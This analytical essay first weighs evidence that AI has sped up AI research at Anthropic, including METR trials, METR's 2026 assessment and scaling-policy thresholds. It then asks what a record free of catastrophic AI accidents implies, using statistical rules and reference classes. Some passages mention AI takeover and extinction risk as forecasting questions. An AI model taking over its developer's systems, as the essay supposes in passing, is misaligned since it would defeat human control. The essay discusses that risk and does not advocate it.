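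score = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *T*)

Here *t* is the date and *T* is the date of the bend. The slope is *b* before the bend and *b* + *c* after it, so progress has sped up by a factor of (*b* + *c*) / *b*. Once the analyst has chosen *T*, the scores determine *a*, *b* and *c*. A slightly different choice of *T* can completely change the estimated speed-up if there are only a few recent models, but it matters little if there are many models on both sides of the bend.

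### One strong model in the spring

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after it released Claude Opus 4.6. The new model scored far above the company's earlier trend. The same scores give different estimates of the speed-up depending on where the trend is assumed to bend. If it bends at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a speed-up of 1.86 times. If it bends at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times.

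A simpler case shows why they differ so much. Suppose a trend rises by 15 points a year and a new model scores 6 points above it. If the analyst assumes the trend steepened a year before the new model, those 6 points add 6 a year to the slope, for a speed-up of 1.4 times. If it steepened five months before, they add about 14 a year, and progress seems to have doubled. If it steepened two months before, they add 36 a year, and the speed-up is 3.4 times. An analyst who picks the date after seeing the scores can therefore get a small or a large speed-up from the same result.

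Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, made a general speed-up look less likely. It was about 1 point above the old trend line, within the usual error, while Mythos Preview had been 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead. If progress had suddenly sped up across the company, Opus 4.7 should have gained too, although Anthropic may have done most of the work on it before Mythos Preview could help.

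In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd thought that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend on agentic coding, and he considered several explanations. The result might be a fluke, and one data point should barely change anyone's estimate of a trend. Anthropic had also been behind on the ECI, so it might just have caught up. Or the model might have used an unusually large amount of computing power. It cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times larger, and Anthropic couldn't keep increasing the size of its models at that rate. It was too early to tell whether one of these explanations was right or a lasting acceleration had begun.

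Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results that had been held back. This is a better method than choosing a bend by eye because it guards against overfitting. The paper found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures, but attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which use test-time compute and arrived in 2024, before AI agents were much use to researchers.

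The public index also stayed close to its existing trend. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI had estimated the trend since 2024 at 14 or 15 points a year. As late as September, someone who looked only at the best public models could reasonably have concluded that progress was fast but not getting much faster.

### Does AI make researchers more productive?

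A more direct way to find the cause is to measure how much AI helps the people who use it. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

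METR started a second trial later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, although both results were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. The bigger problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had kept some of their tasks out of the trial.

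They probably held back the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a programmer spends half her time on tasks that AI would let her finish twice as fast, and the other half on tasks where AI makes no difference. AI would save her 25 percent of her time overall, but if she submits only tasks of the second kind, the trial will show no saving. METR thought the real speed-up was probably larger than the one it had measured, but the trial could not show how much larger. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, so this kind of trial becomes less reliable.

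Surveys don't have this problem, but their results are much harder to believe. Anthropic's staff said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. By October, those who used the company's best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

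Taken literally, a fourfold productivity gain is a very strong claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* illustrates this with a choice between a company whose technical staff have AI and one whose technical staff have no AI but get four hours of work done in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. If AI makes the staff four times as productive, Anthropic should be indifferent between the two. The post describes so large a gain as very unlikely.

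Self-reports can be too high for several reasons. One is that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey was little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The twelvefold figure came from informal polls on Slack, the office chat service. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into gains for the company. People may also count work that they would never have done without AI. A researcher who makes ten charts with AI but needed only one may feel ten times as productive, even though her research has barely advanced.

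Counting code avoids relying on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though it said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the increase still implies a large effect, though others at METR disagree. He calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, AI coding agents more than double each researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried.

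The gain in research depends heavily on how much of the code is padding, which nobody outside the company can check. In a simple economic model (Cobb-Douglas) where coding counts for half of a researcher's output, eight times as much code means 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8, times as much research. If three quarters of the code is padding, useful code has only doubled, and the gain is 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.4 times.

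By the summer, there was good reason to think AI was helping AI researchers, but none of these methods could show how much, or whether faster work by individuals was making the models improve faster.

### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addressed that question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

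Anthropic let METR see far more than outsiders usually can. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says this included scores for internal models, the computing power used in training, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and internal documents about research AI had done on its own. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

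METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani, quotes the report's statement that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the last year as between October 2023 and October 2025. METR concluded more cautiously overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

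Progress across three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, was too fast to be explained by a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. As thezvi points out, the public models alone could still fit that explanation. Adding the newer models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9 times.

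*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was still using more computing power every year, but growth at an unchanged rate can explain only why progress continues, not why it became faster.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thought that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that none of these can explain why it lasted.

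Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and did little of it entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. If METR is right, progress had already doubled with people still in charge, which counts against the theory that research can't speed up much until AI does all of it.

METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration in the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no significant obstacle. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it learned more.

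### How much can anyone conclude from it?

METR listed reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index measures tasks that a computer can easily check, so it may exaggerate progress on the vaguer problems that make up much of real work. Naam's comparison of benchmark trends with OpenAI's internal tasks lends weight to this concern. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The estimate could instead be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

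The estimated speedup depends heavily on the baseline. If Anthropic used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 29, its progress is 1.9 times as fast. If the 15 reflects a couple of slow years and its normal pace was 18, its progress is 1.6 times as fast.

A bigger difficulty for readers is that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for the 80 percent figure. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR.

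Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. The redactions probably did not reverse the main conclusion, because METR could share its highest-level findings freely. METR also started out thinking that a clear acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the importance of computing power, so it was not trying to confirm an existing belief. But thezvi goes too far in taking METR to imply that the full case is stronger than the public one. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about it.

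The most serious rival explanation comes from nostalgebraist, the blogger who had criticised Cotra's model. Commenting on the report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger accepts that Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025 but points out that OpenAI's had roughly doubled in 2024. People attribute OpenAI's change to large-scale training of reasoning models. Nobody attributes it to AI coding agents, which weren't good enough then. Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain a year later. If AI assistance had added a second doubling across the industry, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as they were before 2024, but they aren't.

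This explanation fits the public index well, since the leading models stayed on trend while Anthropic caught up. It also weakens the argument that a one-off cause can't explain a lasting acceleration, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too, and AI agents hadn't caused it. But Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, so the explanation holds only if it scaled up its reasoning training some months later. METR saw data on that training and still thought AI was now the main cause. Outsiders can't tell whether those data would resolve the objection.

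If AI assistance is the main cause, other companies that rely heavily on AI agents should speed up too, though they need not if Anthropic was catching up. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make 1.9 too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make direct comparisons misleading. Public scores may also lag behind the best internal models by months, so a recent speed-up at OpenAI might not have shown yet. OpenAI has since published its own trend and called on other companies to do the same. In *AI #196*, thezvi describes this trend as the improvement over time in how well OpenAI's models predict text after the first phase of training.

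The shape of the trend is uncertain too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well, but that a jump alone does not. The estimates so far are as follows.

| Data and method | Estimated change of pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models up to Mythos Preview, bend at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 times |
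| The same models, bend at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 times |
| Haiku 5.5 documentation | about 1.7 times |
| METR, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, with a separate jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |

All the estimates are above 1, which is good evidence that Anthropic's measured progress sped up. Most of them use the same few models and the same index, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A doubling is a reasonable central estimate for Anthropic but a poor one for the whole industry.

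### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve, also formally defines a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the version in force since July sets two conditions for this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that AI is the reason, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. The company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely by the time it reaches this threshold.

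In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), it was less confident in this than before because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

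Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's study. In early November it told investors in its IPO prospectus that it might soon meet the threshold, and on 10 November it told them that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that, according to the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that model probably has not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed in current models.

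It makes sense for a safety rule to apply before the danger arrives, but this makes the announcement weaker evidence, because it is partly a company's forecast about its own future models. It also doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement, since both draw on Anthropic's data. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that the company would publish an analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stood against the policy. The filing included where the company stood, but not the analysis of its pace.

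### From a doubling to an explosion

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted version, argues that a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms, and AI researchers mainly speed up the algorithms. If algorithms normally contribute a share *s* of progress and computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast, which is 3 times if *s* is a half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

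Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold gain those researchers report.

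The match is less impressive than it looks, because she calls her figure very uncertain and the polls are weak evidence. The answer also depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, then AI has raised the pace by a factor of 1.32. If *s* is a half, this requires algorithms to improve 1.64 times as fast and researchers to work about 2.7 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. A factor of 2.7 is still a large effect, but it suggests the company is much further from automating research than a factor of 10 would.

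Neither figure shows that an explosion has begun. A single doubling in the pace of progress isn't an explosion if the pace then stays constant. The line with one bend assumes a constant slope after the bend, so it can show that progress is faster than before October 2025, but not that it is still getting faster. At least three futures fit the data equally well. Suppose Anthropic's pace has risen from 15 to 30 points a year, and it gained 30 points in the year to October 2026.

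- If the pace stays at 30 points a year, the company gains another 30 points by October 2027.
- If the pace doubles now and doubles again after every further 30 points, the next 30 points take six months, the 30 after that take three months, and the score goes to infinity within a year.
- If it doubles now but each later doubling takes twice as many points as the one before, starting with 60, the pace doubles once a year. Growth is extremely fast but never infinite.

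Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, much as in the second case. That argument depends mostly on the assumption of compounding, which one doubling can't establish. As with Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, the result depends on whether AI's help grows faster than research gets harder.

Likelihood ratios show how much the report should change anyone's mind. Suppose a finding like METR's by November 2026 had a 50 percent chance if AI strongly speeds up research, and a 10 percent chance if AI barely helps. The finding then favours the first theory by a factor of 5, which raises its probability from 50 percent to about 83 percent. If Anthropic was quite likely to get a late gain from reasoning models anyway, the chance under the second theory might have been 25 percent. The factor would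 then be only 2, and the first theory's probability would rise to 67 percent.

One theory predicts that AI will double the pace of research before the effect fades, and another predicts that the pace will double on the way to an explosion. Both predict a doubling, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. The report is substantial evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but it barely helps us tell which of these theories is right.

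Cotra argues that AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice the old pace, because ideas get harder to find and Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before. If the models keep improving but the pace stays at about double, diminishing returns are offsetting the extra help, and an explosion becomes less likely. If the pace keeps rising while computing power grows at its usual rate, that supports the theories that predict an explosion.

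## What does a record without a very large accident show?

METR's study was about the speed of progress, not harm. By late 2026, the record of harm did not include a very large AI accident. How far this should lower anyone's estimate of the danger depends on which years they count, how much people used AI in those years, and how large the accidents could be.

### What counts as a very large accident?

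People should define a very large accident before counting them. Otherwise sceptics can raise the threshold after each accident so that none qualifies, and alarmed observers can lower it until one does.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Steinhardt calls an event a catastrophe if it killed at least 0.1 percent of the people alive when it began, and a strict catastrophe if it killed at least 1 percent in less than a decade. With today's population, those thresholds are about 8 million and 80 million deaths. The lower threshold could also be used to define a very large AI accident, as one in which AI systems do something their operators didn't intend and at least 8 million people die as a result. The AI incidents of 2026 fall far below that threshold.

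Causes are harder to establish than numbers. Steinhardt finds that many historical catastrophes had several causes. The Taiping Rebellion, for example, appears twice in his data, as a war and as a famine. If an AI failure cut off a country's electricity for months, most of the victims might die of hunger or disease, and a historian might not list it as an AI accident.

The threshold also affects how much we can learn from a record without a very large accident. Almost any theory is consistent with four years without 80 million deaths from AI, so we learn little from such a record. The absence of accidents above a much lower threshold would be more informative, but some accidents might already have exceeded it.

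### The rule of three

Suppose very large accidents happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year. The probability of seeing none in *T* years is then e<sup>−*rT*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often look for the rate at which such a record would have only a 5 percent chance:

e<sup>−*rT*</sup> = 0.05, so *rT* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3 / *T*

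By the rule of three, if none of the 1,500 patients in a drug trial has a certain side effect, the 95 percent upper limit on its frequency is 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500.

About four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. If we start the record there, the upper limit is 3/4, or 0.75 accidents a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − e<sup>−0.75</sup>, or about 53 percent. So after four years without a very large accident, we can't rule out with 95 percent confidence that one is more likely than not each year.

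The 53 percent is an upper limit, not an estimate of the risk. It depends on how much evidence there is, so a short record gives a high limit even for something harmless. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that the rule can make side effects that nobody has observed look more common than they are.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that researchers who find no cases of a side effect ask how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. For AI, thoroughness is not much of a problem, because an accident that killed 8 million people would be hard to miss, even if its cause was in dispute. The difficulty is that there is only one world to study, and it has had advanced chatbots for four years.

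### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule in the eighteenth century that gives a single estimate instead of an upper limit. Someone who knows nothing about the yearly probability *p* of an accident might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A clean record of *n* years makes low values more plausible, because each value of *p* gave that record a probability of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The new average of *p*, which is also the probability of an accident next year, is

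∫ *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2)

Four years without a very large accident give an estimate of 1 in 6. Someone could instead start counting in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name. Seventy years without such an accident give 1 in 72. Someone else might think that only the AI agents of the past year could cause one, which leaves a single year to count.

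| Start of the record | Clean years | 95% upper limit on the yearly chance | Laplace's estimate for next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 4 percent | 1 in 72 |
| Late 2022 | 4 | 53 percent | 1 in 6 |
| Late 2025 | 1 | 95 percent | 1 in 3 |

The estimates in these rows differ by a factor of 24 only because the three people disagree about which years resemble next year. For most of the period since 1956, AI programs could do very little and controlled almost nothing that mattered, so those years are poor evidence about systems that write software and operate computers. The shorter records are more relevant but contain much less evidence.

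Laplace's starting assumption matters too. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to the view that AI can't cause such an accident, and otherwise reasons as Laplace did. Four years without an accident had a probability of 1 if AI can't cause one and 1/5 if it can, so their probability that an accident is possible falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Their estimate for next year is then 1/6 × 1/6, or 1 in 36, while someone using Laplace's assumption alone gets 1 in 6 from the same four years. With so short a record, the estimate depends mostly on what people believed before they looked at it.

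### When exposure keeps growing

Both rules treat each year as an equal trial. But people use AI far more each year, and they give it more to do. If the chance of an accident depends on the amount of use, a year with twice as much use is like two trials.

Suppose use doubles every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 2, 4 and 8. Those four years total 15 units, and the fifth year will add 16, about as much as all past use. If the first four years passed without a very large accident, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/15, or 0.2 accidents per unit. At that rate, the expected number of accidents in the fifth year would be 3.2, and the chance of at least one would be about 96 percent. The record therefore rules out only chances higher than that.

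Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive a similar result for software that people's lives depend on. If an observer has no prior knowledge of how often a program fails, and it has run without failure for a time *t*<sub>0</sub>, then the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failure is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

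When *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, this is one half. A program that has worked perfectly for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of working perfectly for another 1,000. If we measure time by how much AI is used, and that use doubles every year, the chance of an accident in the coming year is about one half, no matter how many years have passed without one. If use were constant, the chance would be 20 percent after four years without an accident and would keep falling.

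A permanent 50 percent is an absurd forecast. It comes from combining rapid growth with complete ignorance, so anyone who rejects it needs some other reason to think that AI is safe. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about aircraft. Regulators wanted critical flight systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. An observer who relied on testing alone would have to see a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure to give the next billion even a 50 percent chance of being failure-free. Engineers can be more confident than this if they understand why a design works, keep it simple, and make only small changes to trusted designs. Developers of large AI models have less basis for such confidence, because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line and a new model can differ greatly from the last.

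More use also brings out rarer faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester with one computer would never find such a fault, but if 1.8 million computers ran the same program, it would cause an error about once a day.

Use may be the wrong measure, however. If developers halved the danger of each use every year while use doubled, the total danger would stay constant and the simple calculation with four equal years would be right again. If new abilities doubled the danger of each use, the clean record would be even weaker evidence than in the example. Steinhardt considers a similar question, whether catastrophes have kept pace with economic growth throughout history. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as between year 0 and 1900, so if they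 had kept pace, there should now be far more catastrophes per decade. He doesn't think the data show this, though he would like to see a more careful analysis.

### Heavy tails

Everything so far has been about how often accidents happen. Their sizes raise another problem, which researchers have studied most closely for wars.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examines 95 wars between countries from 1823 to 2003. The smallest killed 1,000 people in battle and the largest, the Second World War, killed 16.6 million. Above about 7,000 deaths, the sizes fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*<sup>−1.53</sup>. Under this law, wars that kill at least 100,000 people are only about 3.4 times as common as wars that kill at least a million. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because extremely large events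 are far more common than under a bell curve.

A typical sample from a heavy-tailed distribution is misleading. Clauset imagines Americans' heights following a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Some 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, but a random sample of 300 people would probably include none of them.

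There were ten large wars (those with more than about 26,600 battle deaths) between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. Clauset tested the common view that something changed after the Second World War and made large wars rarer. He simulated many histories in which nothing ever changed and wars were of random size. About 62 percent of them contained a stretch of 64 years at least as quiet as the one after 1940. He also found that the quiet pattern would have to last about another hundred years from 2003 before it was clearly more than luck. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, this would take only a few decades less.

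AI's four years without a very large accident are a very short record by comparison. Clauset allows that something may have changed, but concludes that any change can't have been dramatic. In an interview with Nautilus, *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile*, he said that a model with more information, such as who was fighting and why, might detect a change sooner. Other researchers have already found signs of one. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the sizes of all the wars instead of concentrating on the largest, and identified 1950 as the most likely date of a change. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) also found a change around 1950, and others around 1910 and 1994.

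Smaller events can therefore help when the largest are too rare to count, if there are enough of them. Suppose researchers had recorded 100 AI accidents that each did at least $1 million of damage. If accidents ten times as large are 3.4 times as rare, as with wars, then about 2.5 of the 100 should have done at least $1 billion of damage, and the chance of none is about 8 percent. If accidents ten times as large are ten times as rare, the chance of none is about 90 percent. A record with 100 accidents over $1 million but none over $1 billion would be good evidence against a tail as heavy as that of wars, because such a record is about 11 times as likely under the second assumption. With only ten accidents over $1 million, it would be about 1.3 times as likely.

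Such a calculation assumes that one law covers both small and large events, which may be false. In Steinhardt's data, events that killed 10 percent of humanity were about a tenth as common as those that killed 1 percent. If this pattern extended to events that killed 0.1 percent, there would have been 0.2 of them a year, but he counted only 0.08. The law may change at that size, or historians may have missed some of the smaller events. The largest AI accidents may also have a different cause from the small ones. For example, a count of faulty chatbots is little help in estimating the chance that an AI deliberately takes over its developer's computers.

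### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show how much more informative a safety record can be when there are many similar trials. In 2016, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. This seemed discouragingly far at the time because test fleets were small.

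Waymo had almost covered that distance by the end of June 2026, having driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of about 58. Allowing for chance, the true average over that distance might be as high as 9 crashes, which is still far below 58.

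Waymo made this comparison itself and admits that no perfect one is available. It has to estimate how people would have driven on the same streets, and its figures for human drivers leave out freeways. But the company starts from crash reports that American regulators require, and it publishes a list of the reports it used so that other researchers can check the results. Small errors in the benchmark also could not explain a 20-fold difference.

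Waymo's mileage has also grown quickly. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) covered driving up to September 2025, so more than half of the 271 million miles were driven in the following nine months. This growth weakens the evidence less than it does for AI accidents, because a mile in 2026 is much like a mile in 2025, and because serious crashes are common enough for a difference to show. Deaths are much rarer. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused only about three in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95 percent standard.

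General-purpose AI has no unit of use comparable to a mile driven. One conversation may be about a recipe and the next about a virus, and an agent that controls a company's servers is doing something different again. Littlewood and Strigini point out that past successes are evidence about new software only if it is similar to the old software, and that nobody has a good measure of that similarity. There is also no human benchmark for an accident that kills 8 million people. Driverless cars fail one at a time, so a company can learn from a crash before it has many more. A very large AI accident might leave much less opportunity to learn, and after an extinction nobody would be left to record the failure.

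### Borrowing a record from other events

When an event has no useful record of its own, forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. Steinhardt used catastrophes of every kind. He counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, so the chance of such an event is about 2 percent a year. For events that killed at least 10 percent, the chance is about 0.2 percent a year, or 5 percent over the next 25 years.

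All the events that killed at least 1 percent of humanity were wars, famines or epidemics. Technology wasn't the direct cause of any of them, and Steinhardt thinks this should lower our initial estimate of the danger from AI. But he argues that AI shares features with the things that did cause them, since it can copy itself, adapt quickly and perhaps coordinate in very large groups. His personal estimate was that AI adds another 10 percentage points to the 5 percent chance from the base rate.

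Base rates this low also make four years without a catastrophe weak evidence about whether AI has raised the risk. If AI had doubled the rate of catastrophes that kill 1 percent of humanity, from 2 to 4 percent a year, the chance of none in four years would have fallen only from 92 to 85 percent.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several reference classes for AI more capable than people. Depending on how he combined them, the probability that such AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. These are starting points that he expects people to adjust. Some of his figures for a fifty-year period are below.

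| Reference class | What he measured | Weighted average | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7 percent | 67 percent |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.9 percent | 6.3 percent |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3 percent | 58.5 percent |
| Existing AI systems | Chance of killing everyone | 0.07 percent | 0.10 percent |
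| Known threats such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005 percent | 0.056 percent |

The figure for earlier inventions is also an estimate from a clean record, since no invention has yet caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff started from a slightly different assumption than Laplace did. After *n* harmless inventions, his formula puts the chance that the next one causes extinction at 0.5 / (*n* + 1). After 50, that is about 1 percent, compared with about 2 percent under Laplace's formula. The estimate also depends on how many inventions count as threatening, which he admits is subjective.

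Narayanan and Kapoor reject this whole approach in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that extinction from AI has no reference class because it is unlike any past event. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20 percent. But the extinction of animals, they argue, is no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and these are the main uncertainties.

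No large asteroid has hit the earth in recorded history, but astronomers can still estimate the chance of a large impact because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics that connects an asteroid's size to its frequency and effects. Nobody has a similar theory of how small AI failures relate to the loss of control over a superintelligence.

A forecaster's track record doesn't solve the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same except never goes below 1 percent. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. They calculate that each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or around a trillion under another, before the better forecaster had a 95 percent chance of scoring higher.

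Before their essay appeared, Freitas-Groff had considered a related complaint, that each side will simply choose the reference class that suits it. He replied that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results is informative, and that the exercise at least shows what a person has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. In his table, the people with most reason to worry are those who think AI will be to humans what humans were to other animals. He also suggested that comparisons can test parts of a theory. For example, if intelligent agents in general tend to seek resources, intelligent animals should too.

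These replies justify using reference classes to organise an argument, but not to produce a figure a government could rely on. A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 covers a factor of more than 1,600, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the method can't settle how large the risk is. But they describe the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree and accept that past catastrophes can offer qualitative insights.

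Their objection applies to low estimates as well as high ones. If past inventions are too different from AI to support an estimate of 4 percent, they are also too different to support one of 0.01 percent. Anyone who accepts the objection can't argue that AI is safe because people once feared other technologies that turned out to be harmless.

### Theories that predicted early disasters

A clean record is still strong evidence against some theories. Suppose that under one theory, a very large accident had a 50 percent chance of happening in each year since late 2022. The probability of four years without one would then be 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 16. The table compares several such theories with a rival theory under which no such accident was possible in those years. In each comparison, both theories start with a probability of 50 percent.

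| Yearly chance of a very large accident since late 2022 | Probability of four clean years | Probability of the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 6 percent | 6 percent |
| 20 percent | 41 percent | 29 percent |
| 5 percent | 81 percent | 45 percent |
| 1 percent | 96 percent | 49 percent |
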